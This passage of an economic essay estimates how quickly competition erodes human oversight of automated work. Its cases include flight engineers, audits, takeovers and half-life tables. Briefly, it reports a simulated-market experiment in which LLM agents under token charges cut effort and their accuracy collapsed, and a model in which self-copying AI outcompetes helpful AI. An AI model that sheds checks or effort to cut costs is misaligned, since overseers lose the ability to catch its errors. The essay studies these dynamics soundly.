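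Liability also helps protect the price of audits. Investors who lose money because of a careless audit can sue the auditor, and a regulator can fine it. The fee therefore pays for a promise from a firm with money to lose, as well as for the audit itself. Trust alone would probably protect the price less. Lenders would want some assurance about a borrower's accounts even without a law, but they might accept a cheaper automated check if its provider offered to pay for mistakes.

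The US immigration service requires a person to certify a translation but doesn't require that person to hold a licence, so the rule does little to keep up the price. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to make it. Anyone who knows both languages can sign, so a translator who checks a machine's draft in ten minutes can undercut one who translates from scratch.

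Even licensing rules protect the auditor's role in signing off accounts more than the hours of checking behind the signature. If an audit takes 5,000 hours at $200 an hour and AI halves the time, competing firms could offer it for $500,000 instead of $1 million, and the client would still meet its legal duty. The law can also stop requiring some of the work. If Chegg's shares lose much more of their value, the exemption for small companies would let it drop the auditor's report on its internal controls, though it would still need an audit of its accounts.

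## Flight engineers: oversight dropped by surviving airlines

Regulation once required US airlines to carry a third person in the cockpit, just as the law still requires listed companies to pay a licensed firm for an audit. In 1948 the federal aviation regulator ordered airlines to carry a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The engineer sat behind the two pilots at a panel of gauges, monitored the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems, and dealt with faults. Almost every airline has now eliminated the job, which was one of the clearest examples of paid human oversight of a machine.

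### Two people or three

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how the rule ended. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, so a manufacturer could leave out the engineer by showing that two pilots could handle the work. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

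Pilots' unions resisted two-person crews. In 1970 arbitrators told United to carry three people on its 737s for the length of the next contract, and Western, Frontier and Wien Air Alaska accepted three as well. A year later another arbitrator let Aloha fly the same aircraft with two because it operated in fair weather and light traffic, so Aloha did not have to pay for the third crew member that the other airlines carried.

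Wien's pilots went on strike in May 1977 when the company decided to drop the post. Wien hired replacements and kept flying most of its routes. After about 20 months, a board appointed by President Carter proposed a settlement that brought the strikers back and let the 737 fly with two pilots. In its *Report to the President by the Emergency Board No. 95-504* (1979), the board declined to judge the safety question and urged a "practical compromise".

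United kept its third crew member until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

| Airline | Third crew member on the 737 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha | Arbitrator allowed two from 1971 | Ended passenger flights in 2008 |
| Frontier | Dropped in 1976 | Went bankrupt in 1986 |
| Wien | Dropped in 1979 | Closed in the mid-1980s |
| Western | Still carried one in 1979 | Merged into Delta in 1987 |
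| United | Dropped in 1981 | Still flying |

The airlines that dropped the flight engineer post early did worse than the one that kept it longest. Five airlines are too few to prove anything, and fare wars are a more likely cause of the failures than crew size, but nothing in the table suggests that keeping the post caused an airline to fail.

The flight engineer's post probably cost too little for market selection to have quickly eliminated the airlines that kept it. If cockpit crews account for a tenth of an airline's costs and the flight engineer earns a quarter of the crew's pay, the post makes up 2.5 per cent of total costs, and an airline that keeps it has costs 2.6 per cent higher than one that doesn't. With the responsiveness of 0.25 estimated for airlines after deregulation, the half-life is about 110 years, and with 0.43, the highest airline estimate, it is still 64 years.

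### The safety evidence

In March 1981 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, called off a walkout in return for a presidential inquiry, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan gave McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and two colleagues 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the new jets. They compiled 230 accidents on US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980.

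| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and it comes mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. In the last row, three-person crews did better. McLucas and colleagues gave more weight to departures, because most accidents happen near airports and a long flight has only one take-off and one landing.

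They concluded that the safety records were statistically indistinguishable and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". But the rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews, so the comparison would probably have missed a modest benefit, such as the third person preventing a quarter of these accidents.

Some evidence suggested that the third crew member did useful work. Two-person crews seemed to report more departures from their assigned altitude, though the reports were voluntary. When three-person crews noticed a possible collision in time to avoid it, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. That is roughly the share expected from three equally alert people, and it does not show that the pilots would have missed the aircraft without help.

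### Retired with the aircraft

Until the early 1980s every large wide-body airliner had at least three people in the cockpit. Key.Aero attributes the engineer's removal to automation and back-up systems. Boeing told the task force that computers on its new 757 and 767 would monitor the aircraft's systems more reliably than a third crew member. Eastern, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep the flight engineer. Both aircraft nevertheless entered US service with two pilots, the 767 in 1982 and the 757 in 1983. Two-pilot versions of older wide-bodies followed, including the Boeing 747-400 in 1989 and the MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, in 1990.

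Airlines stopped buying aircraft with a flight engineer's seat and flew the old ones until they retired them, rarely removing the engineer from aircraft they already owned. Delta retired its last three-crew Boeing 727s in 2003, Northwest flew its last DC-10 passenger service in 2007, and the cargo airline FedEx kept its 727s until 2013. An airline that keeps each aircraft for 25 years and buys only two-pilot models eliminates half its engineers' posts in about 12 years, even if it loses no passengers to rivals.

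The need to replace cockpits slowed airlines' removal of flight engineers. Software companies don't have this constraint, and the one that He and colleagues studied cut its human review substantially in less than a year.

### Flying with one pilot

The current dispute is about the second pilot. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), prepared for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), assesses the risks of two proposals. One would leave a single pilot at the controls during cruise, and the other would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

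In June 2025 EASA concluded that one pilot could not be shown to be as safe as two in present cockpits. It wants more research and new technology first, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Dubois calls this a change of heart in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*. Airbus will probably continue its own research, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025).

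ALPA argues that a second pilot catches the first one's mistakes and can take over if the first falls ill. The union also cites Alaska Airlines flight 1282, which lost a fuselage panel in January 2024. US investigators found that the crew's teamwork reinforced the need for two pilots, according to ALPA's *NTSB Report on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 Highlights Critical Role* (2025).

ALPA lost a similar case for the third crew member in 1981, but that is a weak reason to discount its warnings about single-pilot flight. Removing the engineer left two people to check each other, whereas a lone pilot has no human check on board. The two-pilot requirement also applies to every large airline, so none can undercut the others by flying with one. If regulators relaxed it, the second pilot would become a cost that some airlines bear and others avoid, as the third crew member did after 1965.

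### The Price equation

The flight engineer disappeared through within-firm change. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates that kind of change from selection. Let *s* be a firm's share of an industry's output and *z* the fraction of its own output that people oversee. The share of the whole industry's output under oversight is

Z = Σ s z

Over some period each *s* changes to *s′* and each *z* to *z′*. The change in Z is

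ΔZ = Σ (s′ − s) z + Σ s′ (z′ − z)

The first sum measures selection. It equals the covariance between oversight and relative growth, so it is negative if firms with more oversight lose share. The second sum measures change within firms. New firms add a third term, which is their share of output multiplied by the gap between their oversight and the old average. If half of an industry's output was under oversight and start-ups without oversight take a tenth of the industry, they lower Z by 5 percentage points.

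Suppose firms A and B each have half of a market. A has people review all its output, which gives it a 5 per cent handicap, and B reviews nothing. With the responsiveness of 0.14 measured among US factories, A grows 0.68 percentage points a year more slowly than B, and its share falls to 48.3 per cent after ten years. Over the same decade, A's managers cut review to 60 per cent of its output.

| | Calculation | Change in Z |
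|---|---|---|
| Selection | (0.483 − 0.5) × 1 | −1.7 points |
| Within-firm change | 0.483 × (0.6 − 1) | −19.3 points |
| Total | | −21.0 points |

Selection accounts for 8 per cent of the decline, about the same proportion that reallocation between firms contributed to productivity growth in the countries Dosi and colleagues studied. The example assumes that A's handicap stays at 5 per cent even after it cuts its reviewers. For selection alone to cause the whole decline, A would have to grow 9 percentage points a year more slowly than B. Legacy airlines grew that much more slowly than their rivals when their costs were about 40 per cent higher.

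Selection is even weaker when nearly all firms do the same thing, because it acts on differences between firms. If 95 per cent of output were under oversight instead of half, the same growth gap would lower Z by only about 0.03 points a year.

The split between within-firm change and selection also depends on whether one counts airlines or aircraft. The loss of flight engineers was almost entirely within-firm change among airlines but almost entirely selection among aircraft, because airlines converted few aircraft to fly without a flight engineer and instead replaced those that needed one. A company could lose oversight in the same way by closing its supervised products one by one.

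### Whether companies evolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, uses the Price equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) to argue that selection among companies is weak. He gives the equation in its short form, with only the covariance, and notes that it needs a correction when traits change for reasons other than selection. He argues that competition, limited resources and death are not enough for evolution, and that selection builds complex traits only if offspring closely resemble their parents over many generations. By his figures, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread. Companies have few descendants, and these may not resemble them, since much of a company's character comes from executives who can't be copied.

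Selection among companies is therefore what he calls a "once-off winnowing". Incompetent firms go bankrupt, but people design nearly everything complex about the survivors.

One commenter on the essay replied that a single step of selection can matter a great deal. If one self-copying machine loses the circuit that tells it to stop, its descendants can take over without evolving anything complex. Dropping human review is a similarly simple change. A growing firm doesn't even need offspring, since it can carry its own practice forward for decades.

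That reply shows that selection could remove oversight, but not that it would do so quickly. Selection can act on a practice only for as long as the firm keeps it. If A's managers review their policy every five years, selection will have shrunk A relative to B by only about 3 per cent by the first review.

Another commenter, like Alchian, said that firms copy each other's successful ideas. A third doubted that they do so readily, since few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control despite its advocates' efforts from the 1930s to the 1980s. Dismissing reviewers, however, doesn't require the training and effort that quality control does. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives little reason to expect oversight to last, because it concerns only the first sum in the equation, and the second can be large even when the first is close to zero.

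### Oversight on paper

A firm can also keep its reviewers while their work loses its value. The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn of is an example of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, which is that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced programmers treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop in which training AI systems on people's careless approvals would make the systems harder to oversee.

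In the example, suppose that after ten years A still reviews all its output, but its reviewers catch a fifth of errors instead of half. The official share of output under oversight falls only from 50 to 48 per cent. If both firms make errors at the same rate, the share of the industry's errors that reviewers catch falls from 25 to 10 per cent.

Supporters of two-person crews told the 1981 task force that a third crew member with too little to do became bored and distracted the pilots. If they were right, some airlines were paying for oversight that had already lost much of its value.

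### Takeovers

A takeover can end oversight before customers notice any difference in price. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, spends $4 million on reviewers and $88 million on everything else, and investors value it at ten times its profit. Its profit is $8 million, so it is worth $80 million. Without the reviewers, its profit would be $12 million and it would be worth $120 million. A bidder can offer $100 million, a quarter more than the market price, dismiss the reviewers and still gain $20 million.

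The reviewers put the company at a 4.5 per cent handicap. If it shrank in response as US factories do, it would take more than a century to halve in size, but a takeover bidder could act within months. The calculation fails if the reviewers prevent more than $4 million of losses a year, and a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse any offer. Buyers don't always have lower costs than the companies they buy. US Airways, for example, bought Pacific Southwest, which had lower costs.

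Owners can also divide a company. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) argues that they could move routine operations that need no human manager into separate entities, run by detailed rules in a charter or contract. He thinks they could leave even the broad monitoring of these entities to machines. The parent company could then truthfully claim that people oversee all its remaining work. Fagan adds that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because too many changes are impossible to foresee.

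## Timelines by size of cost handicap

Airlines that kept a flight engineer on the Boeing 737 had costs perhaps 2.6 per cent higher than those that didn't, and there is no sign that any of them failed because of it. LIFFE, the London futures exchange, had a cost disadvantage of about the same size and lost its biggest market within months. The size of a handicap alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a firm declines.

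### The nine cases side by side

The table's growth gaps and half-lives compare high-cost producers with their rivals, except for Chegg's, which measure only the fall in its own revenue.

| Case | Who bore the cost | Handicap | Growth gap, points a year | Half-life | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US factories | Less productive plants | 5% (example) | 0.7 | About 100 years | Shrank slowly, closed slightly more often |
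| British care homes | Homes that paid less than the new minimum wage | 1.7–2.4% | Not measured | – | Lower profits in 1999, worse care in 2016, no clear rise in closures |
| Clean Air Act | Polluting plants in counties with dirty air | 5% | 1.0 (0.3–1.4) | 72 years (50–215) | Shrank, while new plants opened elsewhere |
| GDPR and Sarbanes-Oxley | All covered firms, but small ones most | 0.1–0.6%, plus fixed costs | Not measured | – | Developers withdrew little-used apps and launched fewer; Congress exempted small companies |
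| US airlines | Legacy carriers | About 40% | 8.6 | 8 years | Merged, or cut costs in bankruptcy |
| New York taxis | Medallion owners and drivers | About 5%, or 20% with Uber's subsidy | 60 | 1.2 years | A quarter of taxis idle by 2025; others take Uber's requests |
| LIFFE's trading floor | LIFFE and its members | 3% at most, without brokers' costs | 600 | Six weeks | Closed the floor and survived |
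| Chegg | Chegg | 300% or more | 24 | 2.9 years | Shrank, and gave up homework help |
| Flight engineers | Airlines with a third crew member | 2.6% | Not measured | – | Dropped the post and kept flying |

Dividing each growth gap by the handicap in log points gives the responsiveness. It was 0.14 for factories, about 0.2 for plants under the Clean Air Act, 0.25 for airlines and 0.17 for Chegg. Those figures are close together for handicaps that run from 5 to 300 per cent, so the size of the handicap explains most of the difference in speed among these four. (Chegg's figure is probably too low, because its rivals were growing.)

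The responsiveness was about 3 for taxis, even counting Uber's subsidy as part of the handicap, and at least 200 for LIFFE. Cost had little to do with either. Passengers liked booking by phone, and each trader who left LIFFE made it a worse place to trade for those who stayed. Customers could switch with their next ride or order, and the rivals could serve them at once. The legacy airlines had hubs, airport gates and loyalty points that kept their passengers for decades.

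How long the costly practice itself lasted depended more on how easily the producer could drop it. Union contracts and pension law kept the legacy airlines' costs high for more than 25 years. LIFFE closed its trading floor within about two years, and the software company that He and colleagues studied cut its human review in less than a year.

The fast cases are also the best known, because people rarely write histories of exchanges that kept their customers. A random sample of industries would probably look more like the slower factory cases than the taxis.

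### Half-lives for four sizes of handicap

The baseline uses two figures for responsiveness that come from the estimates of Decker and colleagues for US manufacturing plants, one for mature firms outside high-tech and one for young high-tech firms in the 1990s:

5 / 37 = 0.135 for mature firms

16 / 40 = 0.40 for young high-tech firms

With a handicap of 10 log points, a mature firm has a growth gap of 0.135 × 10 = 1.35 points a year and a half-life of 69.3 / 1.35 = 51 years. The table shows the same calculation for the other handicap sizes. Its second-to-last column gives the share of sales the firm keeps in the model where it loses customers only once, with σ = 3. The last column gives the operating margin the handicap would eliminate if the firm couldn't raise its price.

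| Handicap, log points | Extra cost | Half-life, mature | Half-life, young high-tech | Sales kept if the loss happens once | Margin wiped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% | 103 years | 35 years | 90% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 51 years | 17 years | 82% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 22% | 26 years | 9 years | 67% | 18% |
| 50 | 65% | 10 years | 3.5 years | 37% | 39% |

A firm halves in size relative to its rivals in five years if its growth is 69.3 / 5 = 13.9 log points a year slower than theirs. At the mature rate, a gap that large requires a cost handicap of 103 log points, which means costs 2.8 times those of rivals. At the young high-tech rate, it requires a handicap of 35 log points, or costs 1.4 times those of rivals.

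The young high-tech column gives timelines that are too short for most firms, because a firm counts as young for only five years. If its responsiveness drops to 0.135 after that, a handicap of 5 log points halves the firm in 93 years instead of 35, one of 10 in 42 years instead of 17, and one of 20 in 16 years instead of 9. Only the timeline for 50 log points, 3.5 years, stays the same.

### Running out of money, or never halving

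These timelines are shorter when the handicap exceeds the firm's margin. A firm with a margin of 8 per cent that takes on a handicap of 20 log points and leaves its price unchanged loses about 12 per cent of its revenue a year. With cash and credit equal to a tenth of a year's revenue, it lasts ten months, so the half-life of 26 years is irrelevant. With a handicap of 5 log points, the same firm still earns a margin of 3.3 per cent and can continue operating.

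If the firm instead loses customers only once and keeps the rest, a small handicap never halves its sales. To do so, the handicap has to exceed 41 per cent with a σ of 3, the value that matches the model of Decker and colleagues, 19 per cent with a σ of 5, and 8 per cent with a σ of 10. So a handicap of 5 log points could take a century to halve a firm's sales, or never halve them, but it could close a firm with a 3 per cent margin within a few years.

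The next table applies the mature rate to the oversight costs estimated for different kinds of work. The last column assumes that the firm can't raise its price.

| Firm that keeps human oversight | Handicap | Half-life | Still profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with supervised AI customer service | 0.4–1.2% | 430–1,300 years | Yes |
| Software product company, against rivals with no human review | 2–4% | 130–260 years | Yes, if established |
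| Contract software developer | 6–12% | 45–90 years | Yes with a 15% margin, no with 5% |
| Driverless taxis, ten cars per remote worker | 11% | 49 years | Only with a margin above 10% |
| Customer service contractor | 12–40% | 15–45 years | No |
| Taxis with safety drivers | 140% | 6 years | No |
| Insurer whose staff approve each small claim | 500% | 3 years | No |

Half-lives of several centuries mean only that the effect is too small to matter, because no firm or technology stays the same for that long. The insurer's row is for a company that only processes claims. An insurer that also sells policies and invests premiums has a smaller handicap, because claims processing is a smaller share of its costs.

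### A handicap that grows

Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of automated work to fall exponentially while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time. Suppose a firm spends $100 per unit on everything except oversight and $5 on oversight. If the $100 halves every two years and the $5 doesn't change, the handicap after *t* years is

h(t) = 0.05 × 2^(t/2)

The cost handicap reaches 50 per cent after 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 years, when 2^(t/2) = 10. The firm then spends $10 on everything else and still spends $5 on oversight.

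The growth gap now widens every year, so the half-life is the time at which all the yearly gaps add up to ln 2:

0.135 × ∫ ln(1 + h(t)) dt = 0.69

With a growing handicap, the firm's half-life is 11.6 years, compared with 105 for a constant handicap of 5 per cent. The decline is slow at first. The firm is at 95 per cent of its rivals' size after four years and 86 per cent after 6.6 years, when its handicap has reached 50 per cent. At the young high-tech rate the half-life is 7.9 years. Tripling the responsiveness matters much less here than for a constant handicap, because most of the decline comes in the last few years whatever the rate.

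Oversight may get cheaper too, if software picks out the cases a person needs to see. The table shows how much that helps at the mature rate. The last column is for a firm with an 8 per cent margin that can't raise its price relative to its rivals'.

| Oversight cost per unit | Handicap reaches 50% after | Half-life | Firm starts losing money after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 6.6 years | 11.6 years | 1.6 years |
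| Halves every eight years | 8.9 years | 14 years | 2.1 years |
| Halves every four years | 13 years | 18 years | 3.2 years |
| Halves every two years | Never | 105 years | Never |

A firm that keeps human oversight becomes unprofitable long before it halves in size, unless oversight gets cheaper as fast as everything else. If the cost of oversight is fixed, a firm with a 15 per cent margin would start losing money after 3.6 years, and one with a 45 per cent margin after 8.1 years.

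Suppose the handicap doubles every two years and customers react at once. In the model where a firm loses customers only once, its sales then halve after 3.8 years with a σ of 5, when the handicap passes 19 per cent, and after 6.1 years with a σ of 3. The firm therefore does worse in this model than in the other, although it did better when the handicap was small and constant.

All of this assumes that the firm's other costs fall to almost nothing, which is plausible only for work that is mainly computing. Suppose half of the $100 goes on rent, sales staff and management, and only the other half falls. Oversight then costs $5 against at least $50 of other spending, so the handicap never exceeds 10 per cent, and the half-life is about 56 years instead of 11.6.

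### Which assumptions matter most

The baseline firm has a handicap of 10 log points and had a margin of 8 per cent before it took on the cost. With a σ of 5, charging the most profitable price leaves it a profit of 0.7 per cent. Its reviewers prevent no losses, and new firms in its industry are as likely to have reviewers as old ones. At the mature rate, its half-life is 51 years. The table shows the effects of changing one assumption at a time, ranked by size.

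| Assumption | Change | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit of oversight | Reviewers prevent losses equal to their whole cost | Never |
| | They prevent losses equal to half their cost | 100 years |
| | Their mistakes cost as much again as they do | 27 years |
| 2. Pass-through | Rivals bear the same cost, so every price rises | Never |
| | The firm leaves its price unchanged | Runs out of money in 6 years |
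| 3. Entry | New firms without oversight take 1% of sales a year | 30 years |
| | They take 3.7% a year | 14 years |
| 4. Responsiveness | 0.07, the lowest Clean Air Act estimate | 99 years |
| | 0.40, young high-tech firms | 17 years |

The first thing to establish is the net benefit of oversight, because a firm gains market share if its reviewers prevent losses larger than their cost. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in an experiment that had no human reviewers. Twenty copies of the same AI model, each with slightly different instructions, worked on arithmetic problems. Each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. When the market charged for every token (a unit of text) that an agent wrote and did not fine wrong answers, agents used half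 as many tokens by the end and their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. When it fined wrong answers and charged nothing for text, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. The agents never learned which rules applied to them.

How many errors reviewers prevent depends on how often AI systems fail. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, cite 2025 tests in which multi-agent AI systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, though newer models presumably do better. In the paper's own economic model, a firm can still employ people who are worse than AI at every task if they are better at coordinating others, so human oversight could also pay for itself through better coordination.

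Pass-through comes second, but only because this firm's handicap is close to its margin. A firm with a 15 per cent margin could leave its price unchanged and stay profitable.

When new firms enter, the half-life is 69.3 / (g + e), where *g* is the growth gap and *e* is the percentage of the industry's sales that new firms without oversight take each year. The formula holds while the supervised firms are a small part of the market. Setting *e* to 3.7 per cent, the rate at which US factories closed each year, assumes that each newcomer is as large as the plant it replaces. Newcomers are usually smaller, so the half-life in an established industry is probably closer to 30 years than to 14. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than other firms of the same age and have a smaller share of managers. This suggests that entry could work against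 oversight, though it doesn't show that these start-ups do less checking.

A cost can also keep new firms out of a market, and Draca and colleagues found some signs of this after Britain's minimum wage took effect. A law requiring every firm to keep human oversight might do the same.

Responsiveness ranks last, partly because a firm could not sustain the rate of 0.40 beyond its fifth year. If the rate then fell to 0.135, the half-life would be 42 years. But the ranking holds only for ordinary markets. At the taxis' rate of about 3, the firm would shrink by half in just over two years, and in a market that had begun to tip, it would do so within months.

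### Published estimates of the speed

There seems to be no published estimate of how fast competition would remove human oversight from firms. Pilgrim and colleagues criticise warnings about AI and natural selection for lacking detail on when and how selection will happen. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* applies the selection argument to AI developers, arguing that customers will move to a competitor if making a model safer also makes it worse at something they want. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses replicator dynamics to describe how organisations' rules spread. It counts human oversight among the costs, but allows that elaborate rules may improve cooperation enough to outweigh their cost.

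The nearest thing to a rate comes from a model of AI systems instead of firms. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, compare systems that spend some of their resources on helping people with systems that spend everything on copying themselves. If helping costs a fraction *c* of a system's resources, the helpful type's numbers relative to the selfish type's after *k* generations of AI are

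(1 − c)^k

With a cost of 5 per cent, the helpful type's relative numbers halve every 13.5 generations. After 50 generations, they are down to 0.95^50 = 0.077 of their starting level.

Lo and Zhao count those 50 AI generations as one human generation. If that lasts 25 years, an AI generation takes six months and the half-life is about seven years, compared with about 100 for a factory with the same handicap. Having two AI generations a year accounts for a factor of two in this difference. The other factor of about seven arises because each 1 per cent of extra cost slows growth by 1 per cent per generation in the model, but by 0.135 per cent a year for factories. AI systems in the model have no customers to keep and no buildings to sell, so whatever they save goes into new copies.

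That calculation assumes that people help both types equally. When people give more help to the systems that have helped them, selection takes far longer to settle. In three simulated cases, the typical population took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come close to its final mix, or 300 to 1,100 years at the same conversion. Lo and Zhao also show why a habit that uses up resources can survive. In one example, all copies of a system fail in 5 per cent of generations, and people restore only the copies that were helpful. Helping people full-time would take 10 per cent of a system's resources. The type that spends half its effort on helping grows fastest in the long run, and a type that never helps dies out at the first failure. They present their results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and note that the model leaves out the companies that build and deploy AI.

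Imas and colleagues model firms, but their model doesn't include calendar time. They distinguish gradual job losses, when AI replaces workers inside firms that employ both, from sudden ones, when firms made up of AI beat firms made up of people. The US factory data and the cuts in human review that He and colleagues documented suggest the opposite, that firms displace each other slowly but change internally quickly. Both can be true, because "sudden" in the model means that a small improvement in AI causes a large change in the market, however many years firms need to adjust. The model also assumes free entry and no lasting profits, so in it a firm with any cost handicap that isn't offset by some advantage can't stay in business.

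Their model does give a reason why responsiveness could rise. People get in each other's way as a firm grows, which limits its best size. In their example the best size is

1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where *y* measures how well its members coordinate. With a *y* of 0.75, the best size is 6 people, and with 0.97 it is 57. At 1 or above there is no limit, so the largest firm has the lowest costs, and its lead grows as it expands. Such a market would tip much as Bund trading did. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.48 to 0.68 for present AI systems, which means that doubling the number of agents raises output by only 40 to 60 per cent. They think this probably understates the value of teams of agents, because it ignores the time that working in parallel saves.
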